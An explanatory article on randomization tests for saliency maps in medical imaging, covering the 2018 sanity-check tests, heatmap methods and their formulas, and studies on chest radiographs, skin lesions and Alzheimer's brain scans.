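# Randomization tests of saliency maps in medical imaging

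## Heatmaps in medical imaging and the two randomization tests, to 2018

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an image that scores each region of an input by its supposed influence on a model's prediction. In medical imaging, the model is usually a neural network that takes in an X-ray, scan or photograph and outputs the probability of a disease. The heatmap is laid over the picture and is meant to show which part drove that output, but it is hard to judge by eye whether it does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests that need no medical knowledge. The model randomization test replaces the network's learned weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with random values and compares the heatmaps before and after. The label randomization test compares heatmaps from a network trained on true labels with heatmaps from a network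 trained on shuffled ones. A heatmap that stays the same carries no information about what the network learned. Researchers have since run these tests on chest radiographs, skin lesions, brain scans, bone radiographs and eye images.

### A diagnosis without a location

Most of these networks are convolutional classifiers, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern appears. Later layers apply more filters to these grids, so the last feature maps respond to fairly complex patterns. A final layer turns those maps into one score per disease. Developers train the network on images with known answers, adjusting its weights until its output is close to those answers.

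The answers are nearly always image-level labels: this radiograph shows pneumonia, that one doesn't. Outlining the disease on every image would cost a great deal of radiologists' time, whereas labels can come from reports already on file. The chest X-ray network that Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues described in *CheXNet* (2017) is a good example. They trained 121 layers on a public collection of 112,120 frontal radiographs from 30,805 patients, for which software had pulled up to 14 disease labels per image out of the written reports. For pneumonia, training minimised this quantity for each image:

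$$L = -w_+\, y \log p \;-\; w_-\,(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the network's probability of pneumonia, $y$ is 1 or 0 according to the label, and the two $w$'s are weights that keep the many images without pneumonia from dominating the loss. The formula does not include where in the image the network finds its evidence. A network that responds to the clouded lung and one that responds to a mark that tends to accompany pneumonia therefore have the same loss if their probabilities match.

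CheXNet outputs only a number. On 420 test images it reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.435, against an average of 0.387 for four radiologists. That score measures agreement with the readers but does not show how the network reached its answers. As evidence of how it did, Rajpurkar and colleagues printed six example heatmaps. A practising radiologist wrote the captions, which describe the network as having found abnormalities such as a nodule, two masses and an enlarged heart. Rajpurkar and colleagues did not measure how well the heatmaps in general matched the disease. One of the six patients had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and a chest tube. In that caption, the radiologist credited the network with detecting the abnormal lung. But doctors insert chest tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so the tube alone would predict the label rather well, and the heatmap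 was the only evidence that the network had used the lung.

How can a network that never saw a location yield one? CheXNet's heatmaps were class activation maps, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. The method suits networks that average each final feature map over all positions just before the output. Write $f_k(i,j)$ for the value of the $k$-th feature map at position $(i,j)$ and $w_k^c$ for the weight that links that map to class $c$. Up to a constant, the class score is

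$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} f_k(i,j) = \sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(i,j).$$

Swapping the order of the two sums turns the score into a total over positions, and $M_c$ holds each position's share. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled everyday photographs, Zhou and colleagues trained a network without boxes, then located objects by drawing boxes around the bright areas of the map. The error was 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes. This comparison slightly favours the method, because GoogLeNet, the architecture Zhou and colleagues used, reached 26.7% when its developers trained it with boxes.

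Medical researchers quickly adopted the technique. Bien, Rajpurkar and colleagues described MRNet, a network that detects injuries on knee MRI, in *Deep-learning-assisted diagnosis for knee magnetic resonance imaging* (2018). They made class activation maps to ensure that their models "were learning pertinent features". Each map was a 7-by-7 grid stretched over a 256-by-256 image, so one cell covered a patch about 37 pixels wide. They printed four maps, and in three of them a radiologist found the bright area on the injury. The fourth scan showed a complex tear of the meniscus, the knee's cartilage pad, and the network had correctly called the scan abnormal. But the map was bright over raised signal under the skin, and the researchers concluded in the caption that the tear had played no part in the decision. They thus treated the heatmaps as evidence for the network in three cases and against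 its reasoning in one. When nine clinicians later reread the scans with the network's help, they saw its probabilities but not the heatmaps.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied their attribution method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. They suggested that specialists might use the maps to build trust in the network's predictions and to settle borderline grades. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues wrote that many medical imaging studies used saliency maps "to rationalize model prediction and provide localization", and included CheXNet and MRNet among their examples.

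### How the common methods compute a map

Let $x$ be the image and $S(x)$ the network's score for one class. The plain gradient method takes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}$$

In a gradient map, a pixel gets a high value if a slight change in its brightness would change the score a lot. The maps tend to look like scattered noise, and they can miss a pixel's influence when the output has saturated. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-pixel network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x,\,0)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method assigns no influence to the only pixel.

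Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank image $x'$, usually black, to the real one, and multiplies by the pixel difference:

$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-pixel example the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the method gives $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the full change in output. In general, the values assigned to the pixels sum to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the blank. In practice 20 to 300 steps along the path approximate the integral well enough. Because the method multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, any black pixel gets exactly zero when the blank is black. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, show a black beetle whose centre gets no attribution while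 the bright background does. Air is dark on a radiograph, so a collapsed lung could also get little or no attribution.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes an add-on to saliency methods meant to reduce noise in their maps. It adds random noise to several copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and using more than 50 copies brought little further change. Researchers who apply the procedure to integrated gradients call the result smooth integrated gradients.

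Guided backpropagation goes back to Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*. Most units in these networks are rectifiers: they pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary gradient calculation works backwards from the score to the pixels and lets the signal through a rectifier only if the unit was active. Guided backpropagation also throws away the signal wherever it is negative. With $f^l$ for the activations at layer $l$ and $R^{l+1}$ for the signal arriving from above, the rule is

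$$R^l = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^l > 0]\;R^{l+1}.$$

The maps that come out are sharp and look like line drawings of the image, which made the method popular.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extends class activation maps to networks without the averaging step. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one, and gives each a weight equal to the average gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions in that map:

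$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \max\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k,\; 0\Big)$$

Grad-CAM sets negative values in its heatmap to zero, which discards regions that count against the class. The heatmap is as coarse as the layer it comes from, 14 by 14 cells in the networks of the time. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map and called the product guided Grad-CAM.

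XRAI ranks regions of an image because Kapishnikov and colleagues found integrated gradients unreliable for individual pixels. On simulated two-pixel images where both pixels mattered equally, the method sometimes gave one of them zero attribution, though the two values always summed to 1. XRAI cuts the image into overlapping segments at six levels of coarseness and computes integrated gradients from a black and a white blank image. It then adds segments one at a time, always taking the one with the highest attribution per unit of area, and ranks the regions by the order in which they were added.

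### Measures for comparing maps

The randomization tests need measures that compare one heatmap with another. Later studies of medical images use these as well as measures that compare a heatmap with the disease area that radiologists marked.

- SSIM, the structural similarity index, slides a small window over two images and compares brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.
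- Spearman rank correlation orders the pixels of each map from dimmest to brightest and correlates the two orderings, from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed). Some researchers take absolute values first, so that strongly negative pixels rank alongside strongly positive ones.
- Dice overlap is twice the area shared by the bright region and the marked region, divided by the sum of their areas. Someone has to choose a brightness cut-off first.
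- Intersection over union is the shared area divided by the area that either region covers. If a map lights one of two diseased cells and nothing else, Dice is 0.67 and intersection over union is 0.5.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids the cut-off by trying them all. At each one, precision is the share of bright pixels that are diseased and recall the share of diseased pixels that are bright. A map of random values scores about the fraction of the image that the disease occupies, so small lesions make for low numbers.
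- The pointing-game hit rate is the share of images on which the single brightest point falls inside the marked region.

### The two tests, step by step

Before 2018, researchers had mostly judged heatmaps by looking at them. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that they had no ground truth to score against, so they inspected 200 images for visual coherence. Sundararajan and colleagues had looked for a better test but found no empirical evaluation that could separate the network's errors from those of the heatmap method. The knee scan with the torn meniscus has this problem. According to its caption, the network ignored the tear, but the heatmap itself could have been wrong.

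The randomization tests avoid this difficulty by changing the network in a way that has a clear effect on what it has learned. The model randomization test works as follows.

1. Take a trained network, choose a heatmap method, and compute maps for a set of images.
2. Replace the trained weights with random values. The quickest version replaces all of them at once. Cascading randomization starts with the layer nearest the output and works back towards the input, layer by layer, until nothing learned remains. A third version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained.
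3. Compute the maps again, with the same method and the same images, after every replacement.
4. Compare each new map with the original, by eye and with a similarity measure.

A method that depends on what the network learned should give a clearly different map once that learning is removed. Cascading randomization also shows at what depth the map starts to change.

The label randomization test takes more work because it requires training a second network. The researcher shuffles the labels across the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8, and trains a fresh copy of the network until it has memorised the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it matched more than 95% of them. On new images such a network performs at chance. Its weights are far from random, since they closely fit the training set, but the shuffled labels gave it no real relation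 between image and class to learn. The researcher then computes heatmaps for the same images from both networks and compares them. If the maps agree, the method is insensitive to whether the network learned anything true about its classes.

A small example shows what the model randomization test detects. Suppose the last convolutional layer of a network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first has a 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere, and the second has a 4 in the bottom right cell and zeros elsewhere. After training, their Grad-CAM weights are 1 and −0.5. The weighted sum is 4 at top left and −2 at bottom right. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the heatmap is bright only at top left. Random values then replace the network's weights above this layer, and the Grad-CAM weights become −0.3 and 0.8. The weighted sum is now −1.2 at top left and 3.2 at bottom right, so the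 heatmap is bright only at bottom right.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, trained weights | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heatmap, random weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Ranks, trained | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ranks, random | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The three zeros in each map get rank 2, the average of ranks 1, 2 and 3. Correlating the two rows of ranks gives −0.33. The image and the feature maps are the same in both cases, so the bright spot moved only because the weights changed. The correlation is negative because the grid is tiny. Two maps with one bright cell each, in different places on a 14-by-14 grid, would correlate at about −0.005. A method that traced the outlines in the picture would return the same map both times, with a correlation of 1 and an SSIM of 1, because it doesn't use the weights.

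### What Adebayo and colleagues found

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the model randomization test on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, randomizing it in 17 stages, and on smaller networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. It ran the label test only on the small networks. It also calibrated the similarity measures by comparing real gradient maps with pure noise. Every measure gave a score within a few thousandths of zero, so a high similarity after randomization could not be an accident of the measure.

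Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the upper layers of the network became random, although such a network can no longer recognise objects. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Kapishnikov and colleagues summarise the 2018 result as a failure to pass the visual check convincingly, while numerical comparisons can come out well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), a later re-run, reports that the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was random, and that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

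The correlation and the visual impression disagree because the gradients are multiplied by the image. For a linear model with weights $w$ and a black baseline, integrated gradients reduce to $w_i x_i$ for each pixel. If $w$ is random, the result is the original picture with noise over it. The signs and ranking of the pixel values are scrambled, so the correlation collapses, but a person still sees the picture. Smilkov and colleagues warned in 2017 that a sharp edge in the input can put an edge in the final map even if the underlying gradients have none.

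Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network on skeletal radiographs from a Radiological Society of North America challenge to predict children's ages in months from their bones. They computed a guided backpropagation map for one radiograph, reset every weight in the network to a random value, and computed the map again. They called the two maps, which both show the bones crisply, "virtually indistinguishable". A radiologist who saw the first map next to an age estimate might well have taken it as a sign that the network was attending to the right structures, but a network that had learned nothing about bones produced almost the same map. Of the paper's examples, this is the closest to what a clinician would see. It is a single image compared by eye, but the evidence against the method doesn't depend on it.

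A saliency map of a random network can still show the outlines of bones. Adebayo and colleagues used a toy case to explain why, a network with one 3-by-3 filter followed by rectifiers and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine rectifiers around it are active. In a uniform patch of the image they are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same everywhere in the patch. At an edge some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs. The edge therefore shows up whatever the filter's weights are. They compared the methods that failed the tests to classical edge detectors, which mark sharp transitions in an image without a model or training data.

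In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" on a photograph that contained both, and they gave this as a reason to prefer their own method. Choosing another class means using another set of weights in the final layer, so a map that doesn't change with the class is unlikely to change when somebody randomizes that layer. The 2018 tests confirmed this. Guided Grad-CAM has the same problem because it multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the coarse Grad-CAM map, which leaves the edges in place wherever the coarse map is above zero.

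Some evidence suggests that the maps do reflect the network. In experiments by Selvaraju and colleagues, untrained users who saw guided Grad-CAM maps could tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same answer. However, the two networks had different architectures, and Adebayo and colleagues allow that a map may reflect the architecture without depending on the weights. The experiments therefore do not show whether users can tell a well-trained network from a badly trained one of the same architecture, which is what a hospital would need to know.

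### Why failing counts for more than passing

A heatmap shown beside a diagnosis is supposed to support a claim about the trained network, such as "the network called this pneumonia because of that patch". If a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about pneumonia, produces the same heatmap, then the heatmap depends on the image and perhaps on the architecture, and it does not support the claim. This is true even if the bright area sits on the disease, since an edge detector will also find the outline of a lung mass. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that methods that fail their randomization tests are inadequate for debugging a network, finding outliers in its data, or explaining the relation between input and output that it learned. Good scores on other benchmarks do not change this. Kapishnikov and colleagues included a plain edge detector in a benchmark that blurs an image,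 sharpens the regions a map ranks highest, and checks whether the network recovers its answer. For one network, on accuracy, the edge detector scored 0.552, ahead of plain gradients at 0.532 and integrated gradients with a black baseline at 0.527. It scored below both in the benchmark's other three comparisons.

The line between passing and failing is not sharp. Other researchers had shown that the features of random convolutional networks can support some classification and even image restoration, so some resemblance between the maps before and after randomization is expected. Adebayo and colleagues set no cut-off. The methods that failed their tests did so clearly enough that this hardly mattered, but anyone who tests a borderline method has to decide how much similarity is too much.

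Passing the test is weak evidence that a map is useful, because many useless maps would also pass. If we flip the sign of every Grad-CAM weight in the 2-by-2 example, the method highlights whatever counts against the diagnosis. The heatmap is then bright at bottom right with trained weights and at top left with random weights, and the correlation is again −0.33, the same as for the correct method. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and printed the resulting noise would also pass. The test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not whether it depends on them in the right way.

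Some papers have concluded more from a pass than it supports. *XRAI* argues that its method must depend on the model if integrated gradients do, because it builds on them. This doesn't follow, because XRAI's segments come from the image alone and the network only ranks them. A random network would give the same outlines, and could give the same ranking if the same segments kept scoring highest. The paper's demonstration, a pair of images of a handwritten digit, shows integrated gradients with the two blank baselines rather than XRAI. When Arun and colleagues ran the test on XRAI with chest radiographs, its maps did not degrade significantly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier with a built-in heatmap, reports low correlations after cascading randomization and infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Low correlations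 rule out an edge detector, but the reversed map would give the same correlations.

Complete randomization is also a much cruder fault than the ones that worry hospitals, since no one would deploy a network with random weights. The realistic danger is a trained network that has learned to recognise chest tubes. A method's heatmaps could change greatly when the weights are randomized and still fail to reveal that. In 2018 there was no full set of basic results for medical images. Adebayo and colleagues had shown one radiograph and one method, and their other tests used photographs and images of digits and clothes.

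## First tests on medical models: skin lesions and brain scans, 2019

Two studies from 2019 began to fill this gap, one with photographs of skin lesions and one with brain scans. Only the skin study randomized a network's weights. The brain study trained the same network ten times and compared the heatmaps, a different test that a method can do well on for a bad reason.

### Thirty networks for melanoma

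Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained 30 networks to tell melanoma from harmless moles. The team used 5,403 moles and 614 melanomas from HAM10000, a public collection of dermoscopic (magnified) skin photographs, and held back 200 of each for testing. All the networks started from an Inception network already trained on ImageNet, but they differed in training samples and settings such as the learning rate. Their mean AUC, the chance that a network scores a random melanoma above a random mole, was 0.85.

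Heatmaps that trace edges are a particular concern for skin lesions because doctors look at a lesion's border when they suspect melanoma, so a map that merely outlines the lesion would look like medical reasoning. Young and colleagues tested Grad-CAM because it had passed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests in 2018, and they added Kernel SHAP, which those tests had not included.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced Kernel SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses neither gradients nor feature maps. It hides parts of the image, records how the output changes, and divides the output among the parts. Let $M$ be the number of regions and $v(S)$ the output when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible. Region $i$ gets its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players:

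$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The value of region $i$ is the average change in output when it appears, taken over every order in which the regions could appear. Suppose an image has two regions, a lesion and a dark corner. The output is 0.1 with both hidden, 0.5 with only the lesion visible, 0.3 with only the corner visible, and 0.9 with both visible. The lesion adds 0.4 if it appears first and 0.6 if it appears second, so its value is 0.5. The corner adds 0.2 if it appears first and 0.4 if it appears second, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

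With 20 regions there are more than a million combinations. Kernel SHAP therefore runs the network on a sample of them and fits a linear formula, $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if not. The fit gives each combination the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of visible regions. Combinations that hide or show almost everything count most. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting, applied to all combinations, returns exactly the Shapley values. The answer still depends on what fills the hidden regions, a point that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses. On skin photographs, a black fill would add dark patches that the network might respond to in their own right.

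### A pass without a threshold

Young and colleagues first ran each method twice on the same network and image. Grad-CAM returned identical maps. Kernel SHAP's two maps had a mean SSIM of 0.92, because each run draws a new sample of feature combinations.

The randomization test used one network chosen at random from the 30. Selected layers were randomized from the output towards the input, and the SSIM was averaged over the images.

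| Layer randomized | Fall in SSIM, Grad-CAM | Fall in SSIM, Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the output) | 23% | 17% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 3% |
| 5 | 4% | 7% |

If each figure is a drop from the previous step, the last maps still had an SSIM of about two thirds with the originals. Young and colleagues concluded from the maps and scores that both methods depend on the weights. They had set no SSIM threshold, so whether a drop of a third is enough to show this dependence was a matter of judgement.

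Their other checks make the drops look smaller. Two runs of Kernel SHAP on an unchanged network differ by 0.08, so sampling alone could account for nearly half of its first drop. They also compared maps from three trained networks with the same AUC, and the SSIM varied by 20% on average for both methods. Randomizing the first layer changed the Grad-CAM maps by 23%, only slightly more than switching to another network with the same AUC.

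But SSIM may understate how much a Grad-CAM map has changed. In the 2018 tests on Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation, although Adebayo and colleagues passed Grad-CAM and failed guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM maps consist of a few smooth blobs, so two of them can agree over most of the image and still highlight different places. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) give a rough benchmark in *When Explanations Lie*, using networks trained on everyday photographs. When they replaced the class being explained with a random one, insensitive methods kept an SSIM close to 1, while the others fell to between 0.4 and 0.8. Randomizing the weights split the methods into the same two groups. An SSIM of two thirds would put both of Young and colleagues' methods in the sensitive group, as far as SSIM can be compared across networks and images.

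The two methods probably depend on the weights, but it's hard to say how strongly. The evidence comes from one network, and Young and colleagues did not run the label randomization test. The SSIM between maps of two different lesions would also have helped, since two unrelated maps from the same method can look fairly alike.

### Equal accuracy, different maps

For a clinic, the comparison between equally accurate networks matters more. In one example, a network with an AUC of 0.85 correctly classified a melanoma with a confidence of 0.999, while another with the same AUC classified it as a mole with a confidence of 0.996. The second network's saliency maps highlighted the photograph's dark corners, which a dermatoscope's round field of view can cause. Young and colleagues concluded that this network had learned a spurious correlation.

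Their interpretation may well be right, and it fits the network's wrong answer. But they did not test the network directly by cropping or brightening the corners to see whether the answer changed, so this case remains unresolved, like the knee scan with the torn meniscus.

Grad-CAM was less useful for a mole that all 30 networks had classified as melanoma. The lesion had more than one type of pigment network, which can be a sign of melanoma, but the map covered almost all of the lesion and so could not show whether that feature had misled the networks. Young and colleagues wrote that most of their maps did not clearly capture anything clinically meaningful at this resolution. They suggested using the maps only as a warning. A clinician could disregard a prediction if its map plainly highlighted areas off the lesion, but a map that highlighted the lesion would not justify the prediction. This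 would work only if networks that rely on the corners of the image reliably produce maps that highlight the corners, which the randomization test doesn't establish.

### One brain network, trained ten times

In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) trained a network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using a dataset of 969 three-dimensional MRI scans from 344 people. They trained it ten times with the same architecture, data and settings, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training scans. The networks' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on patients and on healthy people) ranged from 83% to 90%.

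This was a retraining test, not a randomization test. All ten networks had learned the task, and Eitel and Ritter never computed a map from a network with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels.

They compared guided backpropagation with three other methods. Gradient times input multiplies the plain gradient at each point in the scan by the brightness there. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back layer by layer, giving each unit a share according to its contribution and keeping the total constant. Occlusion moves a blank block through the scan and records how much the output changes.

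Eitel and Ritter used a brain atlas to divide each map into regions and ranked the regions in three ways: by the sum of the map's absolute values, by density (the sum divided by the region's size), and by gain (the patients' sum divided by the healthy people's sum). They then counted how many of the top ten regions each pair of runs shared.

| Method | Sum | Density | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 72.6% | 69.0% | 46.4% |
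| Guided backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% | 68.6% |
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 84.6% | 74.2% | 67.8% |

The figures of nearly 97% are surprising because the maps did not look alike. With guided backpropagation, almost all runs highlighted the edges of the brain, but only some highlighted the hippocampus, a region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

Region size explains much of the agreement. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) used a collection of the same size from the same database and found that a region's summed relevance closely follows its volume. White matter and the cerebellum rank high because they are large. Eitel and Ritter had aligned every scan to a standard brain, so a map with the same value everywhere would give the same top ten in every run and score 100%. Density and gain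 remove the advantage of large regions, and the agreement drops.

### Why high repeatability can be a bad sign

Eitel and Ritter called methods that give similar maps across runs "highly preferable". A review, *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), took the result as a sign that LRP was superior. But a plain edge detector would be more consistent than all four methods. Its maps depend only on the scan, so its top ten regions would agree almost perfectly on all three rankings.

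A simplified model shows how the two tests relate. Suppose the variation in a map splits into three independent shares that add up to 1. The share $c$ comes from the image and the architecture, $l$ from what every well-trained network learns, and $n$ from what is specific to one network. Two trained networks have $c$ and $l$ in common, so their maps correlate at $c + l$. A trained network and a random one have only $c$ in common, so their maps correlate at $c$.

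| | $c$ | $l$ | $n$ | Correlation after retraining | Correlation after randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Method B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Method A scores best on repeatability, although its maps contain nothing that the networks learned. Users want to know $l$, the difference between the two correlations, and a retraining test alone can't measure it.

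Guided backpropagation looks rather like method A. It came close behind LRP in top-ten agreement on the sum, and it had failed the randomization tests in 2018. Sixt and colleagues reran those tests and again found that its maps hardly changed when the later layers were randomized. They also found a bug in the 2018 code that had kept the maps identical even after the early layers were randomized. The 2018 figures therefore overstate the problem somewhat, and the bug may have affected the bone radiograph too.

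Whether LRP has the same weakness depends on its rule for sharing out the score, which Eitel and Ritter do not state. One common rule passes back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying by a non-negative matrix at each layer. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices sends every starting vector in nearly the same direction. For example, suppose the matrix at each layer has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the starting vectors for two different diagnoses are (1, 0) and (0, 1). After three layers the results are (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), so the two maps are nearly the same.

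Böhle and colleagues used this positive-only rule (β = 0). A later MRI study, *Patch individual filter layers in CNNs to harness the spatial homogeneity*, set β to 4, so common practice doesn't show which rule Eitel and Ritter used. Their results more or less rule out the simplest LRP rule, because it gives the same map as gradient times input in networks built from rectifiers and max-pooling, and the two methods are far apart in Eitel and Ritter's table.

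Sixt and colleagues concede that insensitivity to later layers may do little harm in Alzheimer's disease, because simple local features are enough to predict it and the whole brain is affected. There is also some evidence for LRP that doesn't concern repeatability. Among correctly classified patients, Böhle and colleagues found that LRP gave more relevance to smaller hippocampi, with a correlation of −0.56, compared with 0.10 for guided backpropagation, although the two methods had almost the same top-ten agreement on the sum. However, the LRP correlation comes from one network, and a map that depended only on the scan, and not on the network, could also track a shrinking hippocampus.

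Gradient times input gave the least repeatable maps, even though multiplying the gradient by the scan should make maps more alike. This is probably because its gradient changes a lot from one network to the next. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) did find the expected effect on ImageNet photographs. The similarity of maps across retrained networks was 0.50 for gradient times input and 0.40 for the plain gradient, and they attributed the high score to the input. Multiplying by the input can therefore make maps more repeatable, but not always by enough to make up for an unstable gradient.

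Low repeatability is ambiguous too, because retrained networks may actually use different evidence. For this reason, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, leaves agreement between models out of its criteria. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), also a review, describes an experiment in which retrained Alzheimer's networks gave different maps but performed equally well, and it attributes the differences to the networks. Young and colleagues interpreted the differences between their skin maps the same way, while Eitel and Ritter counted such differences against the heatmap methods. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) later reported low agreement on chest radiographs as well.

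Fel and colleagues proposed a measure that gives an edge detector the lowest possible score. They trained five networks, each on four fifths of the images, and compared the networks' maps for the same image. The maps should be close when both networks answer correctly and further apart when only one does. The score runs from 0, when the distances are the same in the two cases, to 1, when a threshold separates them completely. An edge detector gives the same map for every network, so the distance is zero in both cases. On small everyday photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.64 and gradient times input 0.09. Fel and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation or medical images.

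The Alzheimer's study had no randomization test, but a later study ran one on a different network. Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, combined several LRP rules and compared the average map with a reference map of where dementia alters the brain. The correlation was 0.64 for the trained network and 0.40 for one with randomized weights, so much of the match did not depend on what the network had learned about dementia. The difference was far clearer when they hid more and more of the scan, starting with the brightest regions of each map, and scored how far the trained network's prediction fell. The score was 0.231 with the trained network's own maps and 0.002 with the maps from random weights.

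## Chest radiographs with randomized weights and labels, 2020–2021

In 2020, after the skin and brain studies, Arun and colleagues ran a pilot study on chest radiographs that included both randomization tests. Their larger follow-up study randomized only the weights, but it set a threshold for passing, which the skin study had lacked.

### The pilot on pneumonia images

Arun and colleagues presented the pilot as a short paper and poster at the Medical Imaging with Deep Learning conference. They trained an Inception v3 network on the RSNA pneumonia collection, a public set of chest radiographs with boxes marking the pneumonia, and it reached an AUC of 0.98. They tested five methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, smooth integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and XRAI. Julius Adebayo gave them the cascading randomization code from the 2018 tests and later co-authored the full study.

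As the team randomized more layers, it measured the Spearman correlation between each method's new maps and its original maps, and the Dice overlap between the new maps and the boxes. Grad-CAM's maps degraded greatly, but those of the other four methods did not.

For the label randomization test, the team flipped labels at random, retrained the network and measured the change in Dice scores. Grad-CAM was again the most sensitive method. The scores for the plain gradient, smooth integrated gradients and XRAI did not fall significantly in either test, which the team interpreted as "an undesirable invariance to model parameters and labels". They leave SmoothGrad out of that list, so its result in the label test is unclear.

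Dice is an awkward measure for this test because it compares each map with the box marking the disease, not with the other map. In an image of 100 cells, the box might cover 20. If the first network's map highlights 20 cells, 8 of them in the box, Dice is 2 × 8 / (20 + 20) = 0.4. If the second network's map highlights 20 different cells, 8 of them also in the box, Dice is again 0.4, although the maps share no highlighted cells.

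A clear fall in Dice means that the maps changed, so Grad-CAM's pass is valid. A steady Dice score is harder to interpret, because the method may ignore the labels or its maps may have changed from one poor match to another. For the weight test, the pilot reports correlations, which compare the maps directly, but for the label test it reports only Dice.

Arun and colleagues also do not state what share of the labels they flipped. If each label flips with a probability of one half, the new labels carry no information about pneumonia. If only a fifth flip, a network can still learn to detect the disease. Its maps should then resemble the original ones, so an unchanged Dice score would not show a flaw in the saliency method.

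### Label tests on other medical images

Arun and colleagues left the label test out of the full study. They give no reason, but the time it takes is a likely one. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a 2023 survey, describes the test as extremely time-consuming because a network needs long training, with its own settings, to memorise shuffled labels. Few researchers have run it on medical images.

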